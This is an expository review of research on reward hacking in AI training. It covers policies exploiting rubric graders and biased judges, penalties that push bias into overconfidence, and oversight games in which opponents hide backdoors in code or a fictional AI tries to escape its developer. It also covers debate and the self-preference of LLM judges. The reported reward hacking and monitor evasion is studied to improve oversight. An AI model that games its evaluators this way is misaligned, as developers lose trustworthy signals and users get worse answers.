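When an evaluator grades answers against a rubric, or written checklist, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. Splitting one verdict into many small checks might leave less room for style to affect the grade. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether a stronger grader makes training on rubric rewards reliable in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the grader. Three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the grading.

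At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three checkers rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the end. This is good evidence that a stronger evaluator can greatly reduce exploitation.

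A better grader can't make up for what the rubric leaves out, though. With the rubric, the three checker models preferred the answers of the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to the untrained model's on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. They rated the trained policy's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Under such a rubric, adding material raises an answer's score even if the grader doesn't favor length.

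The 78.4% may overstate the damage, because judges of this generation tend to mark down padded answers. But the number of incorrect claims also rose during training, so length was not the only problem. The stronger grader helped here too. It roughly halved the fall in overall quality on medical questions and reduced it even more on science questions. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each main configuration only once, so chance could account for some of these differences.

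Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied style more directly by adding biases to a rubric judge. They used the judge's ordinary score to measure quality and gave the policy a bonus for one of four cues: certain words, phrases of blessing, praise of its own answer, or a particular layout. They tested each cue on instruction-following tasks and on health questions. In six of the eight settings, the policy learned to exploit the cue while the ordinary score levelled off or fell. The researchers suspect that in the other two, the policy produced the cue too rarely to learn that it brought a bonus.

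Training a policy to please a biased evaluator can make its answers much worse. On a health benchmark, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. The policy began exploiting the bonus anywhere from step 68 to step 478, and sooner when the rewarded cue already tended to accompany good answers, which are the cues a sensible evaluator has the most reason to trust. Shrinking the bonus from 1.0 to 0.3 barely changed how fast exploitation spread once it had begun, which fits the worked example. However, the biases were artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how many biases of this size a leading evaluator has.

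### When fixing one bias feeds another

If an evaluator favours long answers, an obvious remedy is to penalise length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tried this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy and a leading reward model. They subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token, at three strengths including zero, with four runs at each. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens. But the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy about where they had started, so the penalty caused the change.

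The researchers call this reward bias substitution. Style cues tend to occur together, so discouraging one can encourage another. Hedging takes extra words, and Fein and colleagues had found that reward models often score it lower. A policy trained to be brief raises its reward in two ways by dropping its hedges. This explains the overconfidence better than it explains the lower accuracy, which was the larger change. Shorter answers may also have left out reasoning the policy needed. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change.

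The paper also proves that no score on a fixed set of answers can show whether a bias has been removed or relocated. Suppose one policy's longer answers tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.5 between length and confidence, while in another policy's answers the two are unrelated. Developers train both against a reward model that gives length a weight of 0.4, with a penalty of strength 0.2 for drifting from the starting point. If they then remove the weight on length, the first policy ends up 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 1 standard deviation more confident than it would have been, and the second policy's confidence doesn't change. The corrected reward model gets the same score in both cases on a benchmark of answers written by other models.

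The full proof constructs four starting policies with the same reward model, correction, true measure of quality and test answers. After training, the first policy has improved with no side effects, and the second has improved but picked up another bias. The third has picked up another bias without improving, and the fourth has become worse because the correction went too far. Any score computed from the test answers is the same in all four cases, even if it uses each answer's true quality. The result matters when the test answers differ from those the policy itself would write, as they usually do in benchmarks of reward models.

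Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases. To show that a method succeeded, a study would have to measure both true quality and the other cues in the policy's answers after training or selection. None of the 30 reported all of this. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, 12 reported better quality but did not track the other cues, and 13 did not measure quality after optimisation. The methods may still work. The length correction by Fein and colleagues is among the five where quality fell, but in a new test it still improved the selected answers with four of five reward models.

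### Ways to limit the damage

Developers can stop training before quality declines. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, penalising drift from the original policy had the same effect as stopping early, and it did not improve the trade-off between true quality and distance from that policy. Knowing when to stop is difficult because developers can't tell from the training score when quality starts to fall. In every main run by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training score was highest at or near the end, even when the checkers' score had peaked much earlier.

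The researchers proposed a signal that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and they measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without it. When this gap stops shrinking, the policy has stopped absorbing the rubric's criteria. In every run, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the checkers' score. But the signal would not catch faults in the rubric itself. With the reasoning evaluators that Liu and colleagues tested, even the gold-standard score had no peak at which to stop training.

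Another option is to retrain the evaluator on the policy's new answers so that they become familiar. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds of this with small models and a larger gold-standard model. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold-standard score narrowed, but the gains slowed after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. The most reliable approach was to pool the labels from all rounds and restart the policy from its original state each time. Policies that had over-optimised badly often failed to recover when training continued without a restart.

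In that simulation, the gold-standard model's labels were correct by definition. In practice, people or a stronger model must label the new answers, and Liu and colleagues showed that a stronger model can rate useless answers highly. Retraining on such labels would teach the evaluator to make the same mistake.

Developers can also patch a weakness once they notice it. In experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent in training learned to exploit an AI checker. Adding a general check on style stopped it. But when Lyu and colleagues blocked one known weakness in each of four runs, the policy exploited another every time. They had planted several weaknesses that the policy could exploit, which makes this a harder test of patching than usual.

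The most direct response to the proof about fixed answers is to test the answers that training produces. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that developers can distinguish the outcomes by measuring true quality and all the relevant cues on policies optimised with and without a correction. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and agreement with the user, and trying at least two starting policies. Such a test can still miss a bias that developers don't track. It also needs a measure of true quality, which an answer key can supply for factual questions. For the nurse's question about the wrong dose, developers would have to rely on careful human readers or on another evaluator that the policy might also have learned to mislead.

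Comparing answers from different stages of training may help find unlisted cues. In the experiments with planted biases, Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent the training logs without the ordinary score or any mention of the planted cue. The agent detected exploitation in all six affected runs and estimated when it began to within 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. A cue that looks harmless in one answer can stand out when it becomes common over several hundred steps. But each run had only one planted bias, and in ordinary training a policy may exploit several at once.

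## Does the evaluator keep an advantage over an equally capable policy?

Developers who build far more capable evaluators will use the same methods to build far more capable policies, and the two will often be copies of one model. According to the relative-capability argument, an evaluator's resistance to style depends on the gap between evaluator and policy, not on the evaluator's skill alone. The weighting model supports the same conclusion, because greater skill reduces reliance on style only if it grows faster than the difficulty of the answers.

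In experiments where the evaluator and the policy are equally capable, the evaluator has the advantage on some tasks and the policy has it on others. The outcome seems to depend heavily on what the evaluator can see and on whether anyone argues against the policy.

### Why the overseer should know more

In earlier work describing the problem, Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the diamond example, assumed that developers already have an overseer smarter than the agent they are training. If the overseer also knows more than the agent about which actions are good, the agent can best predict the overseer's score by working out which actions are actually good.

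But a smarter overseer may still know less about a particular action. Suppose an agent has to draw an original picture and instead copies an existing one with a few changes. The agent needs to have seen only that picture, while the overseer might have to search every existing picture to detect the copying. The agent's computation contains evidence about the quality of its action that the overseer may never see. Researchers call this the informed oversight problem.

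The same problem can make style matter even to a very discerning evaluator. Suppose a policy runs twenty analyses of a dataset, nineteen of them fail, and it writes up only the one that worked. An evaluator that reads only the write-up sees a sound method and a confident tone. It may suspect that something is missing, but it cannot find the failed runs in the text. A much weaker evaluator could find them quickly if it had the policy's working files.

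Christiano suggested showing the overseer how the agent computed its action, or training the agent to write the explanation that would most help the overseer judge the action. The second idea conflicts with the rest of the training, because an honest explanation will sometimes lower the agent's score. He also hoped that an agent couldn't exploit the overseer's biases if the overseer knew how the agent had chosen its action.

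That hope is weaker if the policy never plans the exploit. A policy can pick up a habit that scores well by triggering a flaw in the evaluator, without thinking about the evaluator at all. An evaluator that read all of the policy's reasoning would find no scheme, so it would have to notice the flaw in its own judgment.

### What each side has in its favour

The usual argument for the evaluator is that checking an answer is easier than producing one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different question, but its data can test this claim. The researchers took questions that a model had answered wrongly and asked the same model to judge between a wrong answer and a right one. The wrong answer was sometimes the model's own and sometimes another model's.

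On mathematics problems, their figures imply that all 11 judges leaned towards the right answer when the wrong one came from another model. The probability they assigned to the right answer ranged from just over 50% for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to about 75% for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. These judges could often recognise a solution that they had failed to find. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, the range was 49% to 69%. A judge can check the steps of a solution, but it has less to check when a question depends on a fact it doesn't know. The mathematics figures come from only 20 to 144 problems per judge.

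The evaluator can also spend more time on each answer than the policy spent writing it. Extra time alone helps less than we might expect, since five votes from one small judge were hardly more accurate than one. A tool, by contrast, can supply information the evaluator lacks, such as whether a cited book exists.

Comparing several answers to one prompt can reveal what each left out. Christiano proposed building on this by having two agents suggest actions and rewarding the agent whose action the overseer prefers. Once neither agent can earn more reward by changing what it suggests, neither should be suggesting anything clearly worse than an alternative it could think of. This protection weakens when all the answers come from one policy late in training, because they may all use the same trick.

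The policy's main advantage is that it gets many attempts. Suppose an evaluator wrongly accepts one bad answer in 100,000. If a policy submits a million varied bad answers, about ten will pass. If the evaluator becomes ten times more reliable, about one will. The policy also chooses what to include in its answers, and an equally capable policy may predict how the evaluator will react.

### Oversight as a contest

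Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how these contests change as models improve. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. Every model received two ratings in each game, one for each role, on the Elo scale used in chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

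where $E_G$ is the overseer's rating and $E_H$ is the opponent's. With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins 9% of the time.

The researchers then compared these game ratings with general ability, using a public ranking of chatbots based on human votes. They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat until the model was capable enough to play, rise in a straight line, and flatten again once the model played perfectly. Ratings in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy roughly followed this pattern.

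On the straight part of the lines, the overseer's lead over an equally capable opponent is

$$E_G - E_H = (a_G - a_H) + (m_G - m_H)\,g$$

where $g$ is the general ability of both sides, $m$ is how many game points a side gains for each point of general ability, and $a$ is where its line starts. If both sides improve together, the overseer's lead grows whenever its own line is steeper. Suppose the two sides are level today, and the overseer gains one game point for each point of general ability while the opponent gains half a point. After both improve by 400 points, the overseer leads by 200 and wins 76% of games. With the slopes exchanged, it wins 24%.

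| Game | The overseer's task | Side that gains more from general ability | Overseer's success when 400 points less capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify one hidden enemy | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the right side | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a flaw deliberately hidden in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its developer | Overseer | 9.4% |

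The last column gives little reason to hope that a weak evaluator can oversee a much stronger policy. Even the figure for debate is barely above the 50% expected from a coin toss. The column before it is more encouraging for an evaluator and policy of equal capability, because in three of the four games the overseer gained more than its opponent as both improved.

The exception is also less worrying than it looks. To win the code game, an opponent had to write a backdoor that worked, kept the program's normal tests passing and escaped detection. More capable models won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to escape detection.

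The success rates assume that developers close the gap in the best number of steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees an even stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply the chances of success at each step. Suppose the final opponent is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, and both sides gain one game point per point of general ability. If an overseer leads an equally capable opponent by 400 game points, the chance of success is 9% with one step and 33% with four. If it has no lead, the chance is about 1% with one step and lower with more. In this model, a chain of overseers helps only if each overseer has a lead over an equally capable opponent.

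These games probably overstate how well an evaluator would do when used to train a policy, because the researchers told the opponents to misbehave but did not train them against the overseers. The measure of general ability is also imperfect, because human voters may reward a chatbot's style as well as its intelligence.

### Setting one policy against another

Debate uses a second policy to point out what the first one hides. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested it in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of a model could read the story and argued for different answers. The judge could not read it but was otherwise meant to be about as capable. The experiment came close to isolating the informed oversight problem because the debaters and the judge differed mainly in their access to the story.

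The debaters had three rounds and up to 150 words for each argument. A tool marked any quotation that appeared in the story, and the researchers told the judge to trust only those quotations. AI judges read every debate twice, once with the debaters in each order. For comparison, the researchers also tested consultancy, in which a single model argued for one assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge could question it.

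| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI judge | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The AI judge was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the whole story, so debate recovered much of the accuracy the judge had lost by not seeing the text.

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive. Each model wrote several versions of its argument, and another model, prompted to predict the judge's reaction, picked the most convincing. This selection is a mild form of the pressure a policy faces in training. It lowered the judge's accuracy in consultancy, because models arguing for wrong answers gained more from it than models arguing for right ones. In debate, more persuasive models made the judge more accurate, and the right side's advantage grew. They found the same pattern with judges whose reactions they had not used to select the arguments.

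Ordinary AI feedback is closer to consultancy than to debate. A policy submits an answer, and usually no other model is rewarded for finding fault with it. Even when an evaluator compares two answers, neither answer responds to the other. The result with persuasive consultants is therefore the more relevant warning for current training, and the result with debaters suggests how to improve it.

Later evidence on debate is mixed. In the experiments by Engels and colleagues, more capable judges did better on three of four question sets, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. On the fourth set, neither side's ability made much difference. But a judge far below the debaters in general ability still did little better than chance. These results are compatible with those of the 2024 study if debate makes up for missing information more easily than for missing ability. The judges in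 the 2024 study could follow an argument and check a quotation, while a judge that can't follow the argument gains much less from hearing it disputed.

Debate also assumes that the truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested this in conversations between human listeners and either human or AI persuaders. Arguing for the truth helped AI persuaders less than it helped human ones. When listeners had little confidence in their initial view, AI persuaders were as successful with false claims as with true ones. The researchers suggest that truth's advantage may shrink further as AI becomes more persuasive. No opponent answered the AI in these conversations, so the results apply more to consultancy than to debate.

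On the nurse's question about the wrong dose, two debaters could usefully argue about whether wards that record their mistakes make fewer of them. A judge with a search tool could check their sources, but no tool can settle how much weight the nurse should give to loyalty. All the debate experiments used questions with known answers, so they don't show whether persuasive debaters would help or mislead a judge in a dispute about values. Two debaters built from the same model might also learn to cooperate against the judge, which Engels and colleagues left out of their tests.

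### Judging answers from a copy of itself

If the evaluator and the policy are copies of one model, the evaluator may favour the policy's answers just because of how they are written. Researchers call a model's tendency to favour its own answers self-preference. They disagree about whether more capable models show less of it, largely because they measure it differently.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared how often a judge chose its own answers with how often a panel of three other models chose them. The difference was 41.7 percentage points for the Qwen2.5 judge with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 points for the one with 14 billion. They concluded that larger judges are less biased.

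Their measure counts an inability to judge quality as bias, though. Suppose the panel prefers a small model's answers in only 10 of 100 pairs. If the small model can't tell good answers from bad and picks at random, it will choose its own answers about 50 times. The measure would show a self-preference of 40 points, even though the model has no preference for its own answers.

Roytburg and colleagues corrected for this by adding a control. For each question on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference answer, they found another model whose answer was also worse. They measured how much the judge favoured its own answer over the reference, and how much it favoured the other model's answer over the reference, and counted only the difference as self-preference. Across 16 models and 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would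 have reported.

The correction reverses the trend with size. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, the same set of everyday requests Chen and colleagues used.

| Judge's parameters | Probability given to its own worse answer | Amount above the control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
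| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest judge performed almost exactly at chance. The largest made far fewer mistakes in its own favour, and about half of the remaining ones disappeared when another model had written the bad answer. Greater capability removed the confusion and made the judge's preference for its own work visible. This pattern did not hold on news summaries, where GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 favoured their own weaker summaries 18 to 23 points less than other models' weaker summaries.

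Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to remove differences in quality from the comparison. They collected answers from 20 models to 100 requests and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score them out of 10. Each model then judged its own answers against other models' answers with almost the same score. The researchers counted how often it chose its own answer in both orders of presentation. From this they subtracted how often it chose a given answer in both orders when other models had written both answers.

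Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. Bias scores ranged from −0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to +0.31 for LongCat-Flash-Chat. The quality of a model's own answers did not predict its bias. Among the 13 models that could reliably spot a much better answer, six clearly favoured themselves, four clearly favoured others, and three showed no clear preference.

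The subtraction is meant to remove general tastes in style, but it can't do so fully. Suppose a judge always prefers a list to plain prose and otherwise picks whichever answer comes first. Its own answers are all lists, and so are half of everyone else's. When it compares its own answer with another model's, it will choose its own in both orders 50% of the time. When it compares two other models' answers, each has a 25% chance of being the only list and so winning in both orders. The method would give a self-preference of +0.25 for a judge that never recognised its own writing. Yang and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that they could not fully separate self-preference from a preference for similar models.

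The distinction between self-preference and style preference may not matter much for training. If a judge favors lists, a policy copied from it would also write lists, and the judge would reward them. Chen and colleagues found direct evidence that style contributes to self-preference. When they had another model rewrite all the answers in one attractive style, the measured self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 3.3 to 1.4 points for a 70-billion-parameter one. Some self-preference therefore seems to be ordinary sensitivity to style, in which the judge favors answers that share its own writing habits.

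None of the three studies found that reasoning reliably eliminates self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found that asking Qwen judges to reason step by step tended to increase it. But Yang and colleagues prompted judges to pick the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then choose the answer that won on most of them. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models.

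### Shared mistakes

An evaluator can score a copy of itself too highly without favoring the copy's style. One reader of *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, an earlier study of self-preference, suggested that an evaluator checks an answer by, in effect, answering the question itself and comparing the results. Two copies of a model tend to give the same answer, even when it is wrong, so the evaluator may accept the copy's mistakes, just as a person marking their own exam would miss their own.

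A control like the one Roytburg and colleagues used can miss this problem. If another model made the same mistake, the judge would accept both bad answers equally. Its self-preference would be zero, but training would still reward the mistake.

Shared mistakes can also cancel some of the benefit of greater capability. Suppose, for illustration, that a policy gets 10 in 100 answers wrong and the evaluator shares 30% of these mistakes, so it rewards three wrong answers. If a better policy gets only 5 in 100 wrong, but a better evaluator shares 80% of those mistakes, the evaluator rewards four. Training then reinforces more errors even though both models have improved. An evaluator's overall accuracy therefore matters less than its accuracy on the questions the policy gets wrong.

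Using an evaluator from another developer should help, as long as the two models really differ. Chen and colleagues found that training two different kinds of model on the same data reduced self-preference in both, possibly because the models had begun to write alike and neither had much of a distinct style to favour. Developers who saw only the lower self-preference score might mistake a less independent evaluator for a fairer one. To check, they could compare how many of the policy's own wrong answers the evaluator catches with how many it catches from unrelated models.

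## How far can the measured trends be extrapolated?

The measured trends support forecasts ranging from near-immunity to style to no progress at all, depending on the cue. Even for a single cue, the measurements cover too few dates to show whether a decline in its influence will continue to zero or level off before then.

### One dataset, several forecasts

Lukassen and colleagues' comparison of 2024 and 2026 judges shows that extrapolations depend heavily on the measure. For each measure, the table gives the figure for GPT-4o, the better of the two older judges, and the median of the five newer ones. It then extrapolates one more generation in two crude ways, by repeating the difference between those two figures and by repeating their ratio. All figures are verdicts changed per 100, beyond those expected by chance.

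| Measure | GPT-4o | Median 2026 judge | Next generation, same difference | Next generation, same ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | 21 | 3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Mean of all twelve tests | 8.7 | 9.7 | 10.7 | 10.8 |
| Emotional tone | 30 | 35 | 40 | 41 |
| Padding on the better answer | 4 | 14 | 24 | 49 |

A forecaster who extrapolates from the results on answer order would expect the next judges to be almost immune, but one who extrapolates from the mean would expect no progress, since the five newer judges range from 8.6 to 11.3 and only one beats GPT-4o. Applying the same ratio again to the padding series gives an absurd result, which is a good reason to distrust this arithmetic even when its result is welcome.

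The mean stayed flat because large changes in opposite directions offset each other, so it doesn't show that judges' sensitivity can't fall further. Sensitivity to order fell by 18 verdicts in 100, while sensitivity to a fake citation on the better answer rose by 15 and to padding on the better answer by 10.

The order series alone is also ambiguous. Its fall from 21 to 3 fits two patterns equally well: a steady proportional decline, which predicts 0.4 for the next generation, and a decline towards a floor of 2.5, which predicts 2.5. The order test used 439 pairs, and the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5.5's excess of 3 ran from 1 to 6. The two predictions would be hard to tell apart with a test of this size, and halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many pairs.

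These forecasts also assume that developers will keep using the same kind of evaluator. The typed decision models in the same study, which write no text, appeared only in 2026 and cost far less than prompted judges. All eight were sensitive to the order of the answers, with an excess of 8 to 24. Two of them are modified versions of Qwen3.8-27B, one of the five newer judges. When a note claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, these two models changed 26 and 27 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, compared with 6 for the original Qwen model. Modifying an evaluator to make it faster and cheaper can therefore bring back a weakness that the original model had mostly lost. If developers switch to cheap evaluators for training, the trend in prompted judges will be a poor guide to the evaluators in use.

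### Zero, a floor or new cues

Sensitivity to style could decline to zero, as the discernment argument predicts. In the weighting model with unbiased labels, an evaluator with a noise of 0.1 changes about 2 verdicts in 100 because of style. Another tenfold gain in precision would lower this to about 0.2 in 100. If so, the next generation should improve on every cue, including untested ones, as long as answers don't become harder to check at the same rate.

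It could also decline to a floor set by the labellers' tastes. With the biased labels used earlier, the same tenfold gain lowers the figure only from about 4 to 3, and further gains barely change it. Christian and colleagues traced some of a reward model's preferences to its pretrained model, so part of the floor may exist before labelling starts. If there is such a floor, two equally capable evaluators trained on different data should settle at different levels.

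Finally, the known cues could lose influence while other cues gain it. Fein and colleagues found a preference for the familiar writing of particular language models, which earlier lists of cues had missed. In that case, the next generation of evaluators would do very well on published tests, but a new search would find other strong cues.

| Shape of the trend | Published cues | Newly found cues | Equally capable evaluators with different training |
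|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to zero | Keep weakening | Weaken too | Become alike |
| Decline to a floor | Level off | Level off | Settle at different levels |
| New cues replace old ones | Almost disappear | Stay strong | May be swayed by different cues |

The effect of each cue may follow a different trend as evaluators become more capable. So far, the effect of answer order looks most like it is declining to zero, while the effect of emotional tone has not declined.

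A plateau may also come from the test rather than the evaluator. If some emotional rewrites make an explanation less clear, even a perfect judge should change its verdict on them, so its measured excess would never fall to zero.

The cues whose influence has faded most are those that researchers can test without rewriting the answers, by swapping their order, changing a name or appending a note about a majority. Testing padding or emotional tone requires a rewrite, which may also change an answer's substance. The difference between the two groups of cues may therefore partly reflect the quality of the tests.

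### Progress on the cues that researchers name

When researchers publish a test for a cue, developers train against that cue, which can make progress look broader than it is. Suppose 100 cues sway an evaluator, each changing 10 verdicts in 100, and researchers have published tests for 12 of them. If training lowers those 12 to 1 verdict in 100 each and leaves the others unchanged, the average effect on the published tests will fall by 90%, but the average over all 100 cues will fall only from 10 verdicts in 100 to 8.9.

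*RewardExplainer* (2026) goes through most of this cycle in a single project. The researchers used 50 pairs of answers to look for features that a reward model seemed to favour, and settled on six, including redundant elaboration and prestigious language. They then trained three reward models to resist such features, and all three improved on JudgeBiasBench, the catalogue of twelve named biases. These improvements are weak evidence that the models would also resist biases nobody has identified yet.

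The judges of 2026 resist padding when it is added to the worse answer, which the 2024 catalogue tested, but not when it is added to the better answer, which the catalogue left out. This pattern is consistent with models having been selected for doing well on the published test, but nobody has shown that developers trained against it. They may have trained against wordiness in general.

*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for biases instead of relying on a fixed list. The researchers began with seven known biases. A "teacher" model rewrote the worse answer in each pair to show one of these biases, and the judge under test chose between the answers and explained its choice. When the judge was wrong, the researchers asked it to explain its reasoning further, and the teacher used these explanations to suggest new biases. Suggestions that raised the judge's error rate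 on JudgeBench, a dataset of questions with known answers, joined the list for the next round. One of the biases found this way was a preference for new or unusual information, regardless of its quality.

The search found fewer biases in larger judges, but the average bias it found did more damage in the largest.

| Qwen2.5 judge | Biases found | Error rate before | Average error rate with a bias added |
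|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 48 | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| 7 billion | 27 | 43.4% | 48.1% |
| 14 billion | 19 | 37.7% | 47.8% |

Here too the forecast depends on the measure. The falling count suggests that judges become more robust as they get larger, but the increase in errors grew from 4.5 to 10.1 points. Part of that growth is because the smallest judge was already close to guessing and had little accuracy to lose.

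The counts also depend on how much data the researchers searched. In a single round on another dataset, they found 14 biases in the 7-billion-parameter judge with a quarter of the data and 22 with all of it. They counted a bias if it raised the error rate at all, so some may have been counted by chance. The search changed only worse answers, so it would have missed cues that judges penalise. A count of 19 therefore can't serve as an estimate of how many biases remain.

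Lai and colleagues then built a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro, from ten of the biases they had found in the smallest judge. They made 6,200 altered pairs and kept those on which another model, Qwen3-32B, chose wrongly in both orders. After people checked these, 1,178 pairs remained. Four of five strong judges did no better than guessing, and GPT-4o was wrong on 74.7%. The best judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was wrong on 20.4%.

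These error rates are a poor guide to how often judges fail on ordinary answers, because the researchers kept only pairs that had already misled a capable model. But they show that cues found in a very small judge can mislead much stronger ones, and that strong judges can differ widely on the same cues.

Some evidence suggests that training against discovered biases also reduces errors more generally. Lai and colleagues trained two models on preference data with biased rewrites added to the rejected answers. Error rates on RewardBench, a general benchmark, fell from 14.3% to 13.3% for one model and from 21.5% to 20.3% for the other. Training on the same data without the rewrites raised both models' error rates. But the gains were small, and both models made more mistakes on the safety questions than before training.

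Another way to avoid relying on a fixed list is to start with people's preferences. *Auditing the Judge*, by Koo, Jung, Wu and Kim (2026), looks for features that explain why AI judges and people disagree. It then adds one of those features to cases on which they agree and measures how far the judge's decision moves. A regression subtracts the estimated effects from later verdicts without retraining the judge. The paper reports finding both known and new biases, and fewer verdicts that change because of them after this correction.

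This method is better at separating faults from harmless preferences, because it starts with cases where people object to the judge's choice. But it can't easily find a cue that people like as much as the judge does. If human readers also give the nurse's warm answer too much credit, they won't produce a disagreement to investigate. With a far more capable evaluator, a disagreement might also mean that the people are wrong.

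### Measuring an evaluator that knows more than people do

To measure an AI evaluator's accuracy, researchers need trusted labels showing which of two answers is better, and these are already scarce. In one test in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored only 15 of 54 code samples. A model calibrated to the experts labelled the other 39, so the reported agreement is mostly with another model.

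AI judges can't remove much of this need. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, studied methods that combine many cheap AI verdicts with a few trusted labels. They proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such method can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. An evaluation that would have needed 1,000 expert labels would still need at least 500. If the experts can't judge the answers, even 500 may be impossible to get.

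Developers might instead rely on an evaluator's record with earlier models, whose answers people could still check. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using difficult mathematics problems. They trained three models as judges, each by three methods, on answers from older, weaker models. All nine judges were less accurate on answers from newer, stronger models, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Training on the newer answers instead improved accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so their difficulty doesn't fully explain the loss. The test didn't isolate style, but it shows that an evaluator's record with one generation of models can overstate its accuracy on the next.

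Flip tests change a cue and check whether the verdict changes. They don't require a label for the better answer, so they should still work when the evaluator has more knowledge than any person. But they require a rewrite that leaves the substance alone, and rewriting models often change more than they should. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that a model asked to change an answer's sentiment may also fix its typos. A reward model that penalizes typos would then seem to respond to sentiment.

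Reber and colleagues address this by rewriting twice. If the original answer is negative, a model makes it positive, then makes that version negative again. The researchers compare the two rewrites and ignore the original. Both rewrites have been through the model, so both have lost their typos. Reber and colleagues proved that the average difference in score gives the true effect under two main conditions. The unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must add to the effects of everything else.

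Changing emotional tone may violate the first condition. Rewriting a calm explanation to sound angry can muddle its steps, while rewriting it to sound calm again may make them clearer. The two versions would then differ in clarity as well as tone, and a second rewrite would not cancel the difference in clarity.

People can check whether a rewrite changed only the style, but only if they understand the substance. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI judges rate research ideas, had two people compare 320 ideas with rewritten versions. They found that 93.1% of the rewrites kept the scientific substance and 90.9% kept the same apparent quality. Among the most heavily promotional rewrites, only 82.5% kept the same apparent quality. A perfect judge could therefore be right to score the two versions differently in some of these pairs. When the work is beyond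 human experts, the checkers might not notice that a rewrite changed the substance. For example, a rewrite that makes a theorem sound more confident might change "almost every" to "every", which would make a true statement false.

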